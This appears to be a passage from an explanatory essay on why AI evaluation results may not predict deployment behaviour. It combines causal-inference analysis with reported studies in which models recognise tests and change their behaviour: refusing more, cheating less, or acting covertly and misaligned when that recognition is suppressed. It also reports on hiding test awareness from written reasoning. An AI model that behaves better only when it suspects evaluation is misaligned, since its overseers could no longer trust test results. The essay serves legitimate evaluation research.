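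The evaluator would need about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of drawing at least one with z = 1. If z = 1 means that the model detects no sign of a test, ε is the share of test inputs realistic enough to pass as ordinary use, and the evaluator could raise ε instead of adding inputs. The bound depends almost entirely on the product of m and ε, so making 1% of the 1,000 inputs realistic would help as much as running 100,000 inputs of the original kind.

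The bound assumes that the two models give identical outputs whenever z is 0, that the test inputs are independent of one another, and that the evaluator has no data from deployment and no access to the models' internals. These are strong assumptions, and an evaluator may be able to tell real models apart in other ways. Srivastava notes that the bound describes the worst case and does not imply that typical trained models behave like this. The bound also does not require a model to recognise that it is being tested. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that developers rarely tested in snow, bought by someone who lives where it always snows.

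An evaluator with deployment data and access to the model's internals can get around the bound. Suppose a probe, which reads the model's activations, flags 80% of inputs with z = 1 and 10% of the others. If it flags 24% of a sample of deployment inputs, the true share of inputs with z = 1 is (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 20%. The evaluator still has to find out how the model behaves on those inputs.

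### Whether models can detect tests

All of this matters only if real models detect tests and then behave differently. These are two separate findings, and whether a model mentions the test in its output or written reasoning is a third.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured detection by asking 12 models whether transcripts came from evaluations, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from deployment. Each model had its own selection of up to five questions, because some questions worked better with some models than with others. The models' AUC, where guessing gives 0.5, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models tested were each the best of their family.

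Li and colleagues treat these results as an upper limit on what models would notice without being asked, assuming that the models answered honestly. They did not measure whether detecting a test changed how the models behaved.

They also found a confounder in this kind of measurement. Six models each judged deployment transcripts generated by all six. Which model generated a transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in how test-like it seemed, and every judge found those from Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. If the deployment transcripts in a collection come from different models than the evaluation transcripts, a judge may partly be recognising a model's style. The effect remained even when another model rewrote as many as nine of the last messages. Simulations of deployment that reuse old conversations may therefore keep traces of the earlier model, although it is unclear whether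 these traces affect behaviour.

Some models also distinguish tests from real use internally, without being asked. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They compared each model's activations on 16 pairs of prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and used the average difference as a probe. At each model's best layer, the probe separated real users' messages from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark, with an AUC above 0.7. However, the messages and benchmark questions also differ in subject and style, so the probe may have picked up those differences too.

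### Whether models mention the test

The six models rarely mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues generated three answers to each of 1,000 MASK prompts and used GPT-5.4 to look for signs of evaluation awareness. It found none in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. Prompts that the probe scored as more test-like were hardly more likely to produce such remarks. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and for four of the six models it was weaker than the strongest correlation from random directions. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore poor evidence that it has not detected one.

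Heidari and colleagues then changed the activations directly. Pushing them towards the "AI evaluator" side made models mention tests more, by roughly 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. This shows that the internal direction can influence what a model writes about tests, but not that it affects the model's honesty.

Vishwarupe and colleagues report results from another method, developed at Anthropic, which translates activations into text. It detected signs that the model recognised a test in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. They compare these figures with the roughly 9% of transcripts in which Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned a test during an alignment evaluation. The difference suggests that models recognise more tests than they mention, but the figures come from different tests, so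 their ratio is not a reliable measure of the gap.

Mentions of tests may also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the underlying model as among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. The company considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. OpenAI uses the broader term *metagaming* for reasoning about oversight or feedback from outside the scenario, and warns that such reasoning may not stay legible.

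### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that add a cue and keep the request the same. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models on 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. Each request appeared without a note and with each of four notes, which produced 47,880 answers.

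| Note added to the request | Change in refusal of harmful requests (points) | Change in refusal of harmless requests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| This is a formal AI safety evaluation | +13.8 | +3.9 |
| The same information as a configuration tag | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| A safety team reviews the logged answers | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| The company logs answers to improve its product | +2.5 | +0.4 |

The explicit note raised refusal of harmful requests in all 24 combinations of model and language, by an average of 10.6 points in English and 14.4 points in the Indian languages. Mentioning a safety team had a larger effect than mentioning logging alone, so the models were not reacting only to being monitored. But an explicit note is a stronger cue than most tests contain, and the experiment does not show how much models change their behaviour when they have to recognise a test for themselves. The models had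 at most 72 billion parameters, and the researchers turned off reasoning in the two that had it.

Garg and colleagues cite a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), which found that verbalised evaluation awareness has only a limited effect on behaviour. Awareness that models do not verbalise could still have a large effect, because what a model says is a poor guide to what it has detected.

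Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Unexpectedly, all six made the right decision less often in OpenAI's evaluations than in comparable production situations. The production cases were not identical to the tests, so other differences may have contributed to this gap.

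In an experiment within the evaluations, Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling the models they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the evaluation's objective shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. The models that most often stated a wrong objective also had the largest gaps between evaluation and production. Recognition therefore seems to be more than a yes-or-no variable, since a model that detects a test may still misjudge its purpose. The explicit note in the multilingual study told the models that the test was about safety, which might explain why it had such a large effect.

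The same cue can affect two similar models very differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added a line to the start of a task that tempted models to cheat: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Claude Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The results, which peralice calls very tentative, come from a single task chosen because an earlier experiment had made it look especially revealing. But if the difference is real, an evaluator cannot measure the effect of recognition in one model and use it to correct the next model's score.

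Researchers can also suppress recognition instead of adding a cue. In work on scheming by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which Vishwarupe and colleagues discuss, models acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed reasoning about the test, and less often when the researchers introduced such reasoning. Training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may disappear when a model does not suspect a test.

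Anthropic tried a similar intervention on Claude Mythos Preview. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, suppressing the internal representations associated with evaluation awareness increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with human misuse. Such interventions can have side effects. In the study by Heidari and colleagues, strong steering made one of the models return empty answers.

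More recent system cards examine how often models recognise tests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than its predecessors. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had a judge model score transcripts using readings from Mythos 5.2's internals. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the judge connected awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which reports these figures, objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much behaviour changed, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because a judge can connect awareness to a choice that the model would have made anyway.

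OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, and advises readers to consider that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. Repeating the same tasks while suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested would show how much of a good result depends on that recognition. But as Vishwarupe and colleagues point out, such a test still differs from deployment in many other ways, so its result is not yet a forecast of what users will see.

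## When training and release decisions change the hidden causes

A forecast of what users will see depends on mechanisms that the company estimated from earlier models and requests. The forecast can still be valid if some of these mechanisms differ in deployment, as long as the analyst knows which ones and the others stay the same. Retraining makes this hard to guarantee because a single round of training can change many mechanisms at once.

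### Modularity

Modularity is the assumption that one mechanism in a causal graph can change while the others stay as they are. Interventions and selection diagrams both depend on it.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) discusses a related principle, independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, changing one mechanism does not change another, and knowing one gives no information about another. In the paper's example, countries lie at different altitudes, but the physical law that relates altitude to air temperature is the same everywhere.

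An AI model has no comparable separation. Its exam answers, code and refusals all depend on the same weights, so training aimed at one can alter the others. Kenton and colleagues also identify a general exception to the principle. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects, so an agent's decision rule depends on other mechanisms. A training process fits this definition even when the finished model does not, because the same process produces a different model if the benchmark or the users' ratings change.

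### Three generations of models

Suppose the invented company retrains its models twice. In every generation, half of the models have high capability and all of them get a wide release. Each new training method makes a high score more likely, especially for weak models.

| Generation | P(high score), capable models | P(high score), weak models | Models with a high score | Success after a high score | Success after a low score | Success overall |
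|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 50% | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 75% | 60% | 40% | 55% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 92.5% | 55.7% | 46.7% | 55% |

For the third generation, the calculation is

P(C high | S high) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 0.514

P(D success | S high) = 0.514 × 0.8 + 0.486 × 0.3 = 0.557

By then a high score raises the expected success rate only from 55% to 55.7%. A company that still used the first generation's rates would expect 0.925 × 0.70 + 0.075 × 0.40 = 67.8% of the new models to succeed. Yet the mixed graph has the same edges in all three generations, because its arrows show which variables affect the score but not how strongly.

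Modularity holds in this example. Only the score's mechanism changed, so the success rate under a wide release is still 55%, and the company could keep using that estimate. The trouble is that the company can't tell from the scores alone which mechanism has changed. When 75% of the second generation score high, it could also suppose that the test works as before and that capability has risen. The share u of capable models would then satisfy

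0.8 × u + 0.2 × (1 − u) = 0.75

This gives u = 0.917 and a success rate of 75.8%. If training may have changed both mechanisms, any success rate from 30% to 80% is consistent with the same scores. If training may also have changed how well capable models serve users, the scores don't constrain the success rate.

### Policies that respond to other policies

An analyst can draw the mechanisms in the graph. Kenton and colleagues give every variable a mechanism node, which stands for the rule that determines the variable's value. An arrow from one mechanism node to another means the second rule responds to the first.

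In their main example, a mouse goes left or right to look for cheese and slips the wrong way on ice a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right in 90% of trials, so the mouse learns to go right. If experimenters put it on the left in 90% of trials, the mouse learns to go left, so the cheese's mechanism node has an arrow to the mouse's. But if they move the cheese only once, after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse's rule stays the same.

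*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) calls a change "pre-policy" if agents know about it when they choose their policies, and "post-policy" if it comes afterwards. The difference matters if the company decides to release only high-scoring models widely. If it applies this rule to models already trained without the benchmark in mind, 70% of the widely released models succeed. If it announces the rule in advance and its teams respond by training every model for the benchmark, only 60% do. In that case, the graph needs an arrow from the release mechanism to the training mechanism, even though training comes before release.

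Hammond and colleagues apply their method to home insurance in the UK, where insurers charged new customers less than renewing ones. The regulator proposed banning this price difference and expected renewing customers to pay less. In a simplified model with two insurers, renewing customers paid £244 before the ban and either £250 or £288 after it. Many customers were unwilling to switch, so the insurers did better by charging everyone a high price than by competing for the customers who would switch.

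Using mechanism nodes requires assumptions about how agents choose, and even these may not produce a single answer. Before the ban, rational behaviour could lead 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72% of customers to switch insurer. Afterwards, it could lead 0% or 43.2% to switch. The ban might therefore have reduced switching by as much as 72 percentage points or increased it by as much as 43.2. Hammond and colleagues get a single figure, a fall of 14.4 points, by giving every rational outcome equal weight.

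Kenton and colleagues' method for discovering agents assumes that agents always choose the best available policy, and that experimenters can set each mechanism and let the agents adapt. For an AI developer, each such experiment could require another training run. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that adding mechanism nodes to the diagram can change whether the method finds an agent, even though the diagrams with and without them describe essentially the same system.

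### Feedback from deployment to training

Deployment can also change the data that developers use for the next round of training. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) uses an ADMG to model a system that warns of bad outcomes so that someone can prevent them. In the paper's example, half of all people have the bad outcome before the system exists. Developers train the system on records from that period, and it raises an alarm for everyone whose risk is above 50%. Staff then prevent the outcome for all of these people. Under the example's risk formula, the share of bad outcomes falls to about 22%.

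In the new records, the people at highest risk have no bad outcomes. A system that learns this pattern rates them as safe and raises no alarms, so the share returns to 50%. The retrained system fits its data well but undoes the benefit of the old one.

An analyst can keep loops out of the graph by unrolling it over time, with a separate copy of each variable for every period, so that success in one generation has an arrow to training in the next. However, each copy has its own mechanism, and a company with three generations has very little data on how mechanisms change between them. It has to assume that most mechanisms stay the same, which is the assumption in doubt.

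Boeken and colleagues define the retraining effect as the average outcome under the new system minus the average under the old one. They show that records from the old system do not determine this effect without an experiment or further measurements. Measuring variables that account for the system's whole influence on the outcome, such as the action staff take, would be enough if the analyst measured them under both systems.

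Alternatively, the analyst can keep one copy of each variable and allow loops. Suppose low scores lead a company to do more benchmark training, which raises scores. The training budget affects the amount of training, and the difficulty of the benchmark affects the score:

budget → training ⇄ score ← difficulty

The usual separation rule implies that, in this graph, budget and difficulty are independent among models with the same training and the same score. Forré and Mooij (2017), in *Markov Properties for Graphical Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, explain that such independences can fail when the equations are not linear. Their alternative, σ-separation, implies fewer independences. Under this rule, holding a non-collider fixed blocks a path only if an arrow on the path leads from that variable to one outside its loop. Here the arrows between training and score stay inside the loop,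 so σ-separation does not imply that budget and difficulty are independent.

Forré and Mooij prove that the independences σ-separation does imply hold even with hidden causes, if the equations in each loop have suitable solutions. The analyst therefore has fewer independences to check and must also assume that the loop reaches a stable state. That assumption is doubtful if every rise in scores leads someone to publish a harder benchmark, and every new benchmark leads to more training.

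### Releases chosen by score

A company usually has no deployment records for models it decided not to release. Latent projection has no rule for missing cases, but *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (Chen, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) provides one, which lets a two-headed edge represent selection as well as a hidden common cause.

Chen and colleagues give the example of a mechanic who sees only cars that have failed to start. A car starts if its battery is charged and its starter works. Suppose each part fails in 10% of all cars, independently of the other. Among the cars at the garage, the conditions of the two parts are related, because a car with a working starter must have a flat battery. Charging the battery will start only 47% of these cars, while an analyst who ignored the selection would expect 90%. The graph for the garage has the edge battery ↔ starter,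 although the parts share no cause.

The same thing happens if the company releases only high scorers. Among these models, 70% of those without extra training (B) succeed under wide release, compared with 60% of those with extra training. Chen and colleagues' rule adds the edge B ↔ D, and standard methods for calculating causal effects then apply to the released models. For example, if the company had varied how widely it released them, it could still calculate the effect of breadth.

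However, the new graph describes only the selected cases, and Chen and colleagues warn that variables that influence selection lose their usual causal meaning. If half of all models had the extra training, the released models would have a success rate of 64%. If every model had it, more weak models would score high, and the success rate among released models would fall to 60%. The graph has no arrow from training to success, so it wrongly implies that the rate would stay at 64%.

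### Tests and deployments with different variables

All these repairs assume that one set of variables describes both testing and deployment. A test may record only whether a model has a tool, while the deployment log records whether that tool is a web browser or a terminal. Causal abstraction is the study of maps between causal models at different levels of detail. A map is exact if intervening in the detailed model and then translating to the coarse one gives the same result as translating first and then intervening. If users succeed 80% of the time when the model has a browser and 60% when it has a terminal, having a tool has no single effect on success, so a map that merges the two tools cannot be exact.

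A map that is exact in one environment can also fail in another. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) therefore proposes a compromise, requiring a map to work across a limited range of environments.

*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) uses such maps to carry results from one population to another. Its method looks for a single map that converts the results of every intervention in the first population into those in the second. If there is no exact map, the method takes the best approximate one and calculates how wrong it could be. This gives an interval for the effect in the new population, even where transportability theory provides no formula or nobody has data from that population.

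Their method does not help with the two tools, because it requires both populations to have the same variables and graph. The analyst must also know which mechanisms differ and set a limit on how much they differ, and the practical version assumes linear relationships. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) notes that analysts often do not fully know the graph or which mechanisms have changed.

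Felekis and colleagues found in their experiments that the intervals contained the true effect once the assumed limit was large enough. But they counted an interval as informative if its width was less than ten times the average size of the effects they were estimating. By that standard, an interval almost 600 percentage points wide would count as informative about a success rate of 60%.

### Independences that training creates

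Developers can deliberately train a model so that several effects cancel exactly. This can violate faithfulness, the assumption that data have no independences beyond those the graph implies. The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence, which does not apply when the cancellation is a result of deliberate training.

Suppose a developer's model refuses French requests more often than English ones. In the test, 60% of French requests and 20% of English ones concern medicine, and the model refuses medical requests more often than others. The developer trains the model until the two languages have equal refusal rates, which the training achieves by making the model less likely to refuse French requests on every topic.

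| Language | Refusal of medical requests | Refusal of other requests | Refusal overall in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 22% | 2% | 14% |
| English | 30% | 10% | 14% |

Language still affects refusal directly and through the topic, but the two effects cancel in the test. If 20% of users' requests in each language are medical, the model will refuse 6% of French requests and 14% of English ones.

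A program that infers graphs from independences would make two mistakes here. It would leave out the edge between language and refusal, because the two are independent in the test. It would then treat topic as a collider, since language and refusal become dependent among requests on the same topic. That would imply that topic does not affect refusal, but topic raises the refusal rate by 20 percentage points.

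The cancellation need not be exact, because with 1,000 requests in each language, a standard significance test would miss a remaining gap of 3 percentage points about half the time. A developer can avoid the problem by comparing refusal rates within each topic, but only if it has recorded the topic of each request.

### Related models and equal scores

The calculations so far treat each model as a separate draw from some population, but models fine-tuned from the same base have a common cause that a graph of the variables within a single case does not show. If m models come from each base and the outcomes of two models with the same base have a correlation of ρ, then n models are worth only

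n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Telling the two explanations of the second generation's scores apart, with success rates of 55% and 75.8%, would take about 40 independent models at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. With ten models from each base and a correlation of 0.5, it would take about 225. A company with only four base models could never reach the equivalent of more than eight independent models at that correlation, however many versions it fine-tuned.

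Models can also differ in deployment when their training and scores are nearly the same. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained groups of models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the arbitrary choices made during training. Within each group, the models did about equally well on ordinary test data but differed more when conditions changed. For example, models that looked for diabetic damage in photographs of the eye varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

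Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later found a similar case in language models that performed equally well until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. These models differed in their training data, though, and not just in their seeds.

A random seed that affects deployment results but not the evaluation score adds variation that the score cannot predict. The seed is not a confounder, because it does not affect both, so it adds no two-headed edge to the graph. Because of this variation, even a company with the right graph and plenty of data would make errors about individual models, and it could reduce them only by testing each model under conditions closer to use.

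### One frozen model over a short period

Most of these difficulties come from using old models to forecast new ones. They are much less serious if the graph describes a single model with fixed weights and each case is a request or a user. Kenton and colleagues point out that a trained policy generally does not adapt if its actions start having different effects. Boeken and colleagues likewise treat a prediction system's parameters as constant within each period, and the cases as independent draws given those parameters.

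Such a graph is good enough for a decision if

- the model's instructions, tools and filters stay fixed along with its weights;
- users don't change what they ask or how they ask it as they get used to the model, or the company can measure the change;
- one user's results don't affect another's; and
- the decision concerns this model and not its successor.

Evaluation results can change even when a model's weights stay fixed. Anthropic's instruction to keep its coding assistant's replies short lowered one evaluation result by 3% without any retraining. A model with fixed weights can also still react to signs of a test, but it should keep reacting in the same way, so an evaluator can measure the reaction.

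If only the mix of requests changes, the earlier example with hard requests meets these conditions, and the company can update its forecast by tracking the share of requests that are hard. Once the company retrains the model, the success rates for hard and easy requests may both change, so it has to estimate them again.
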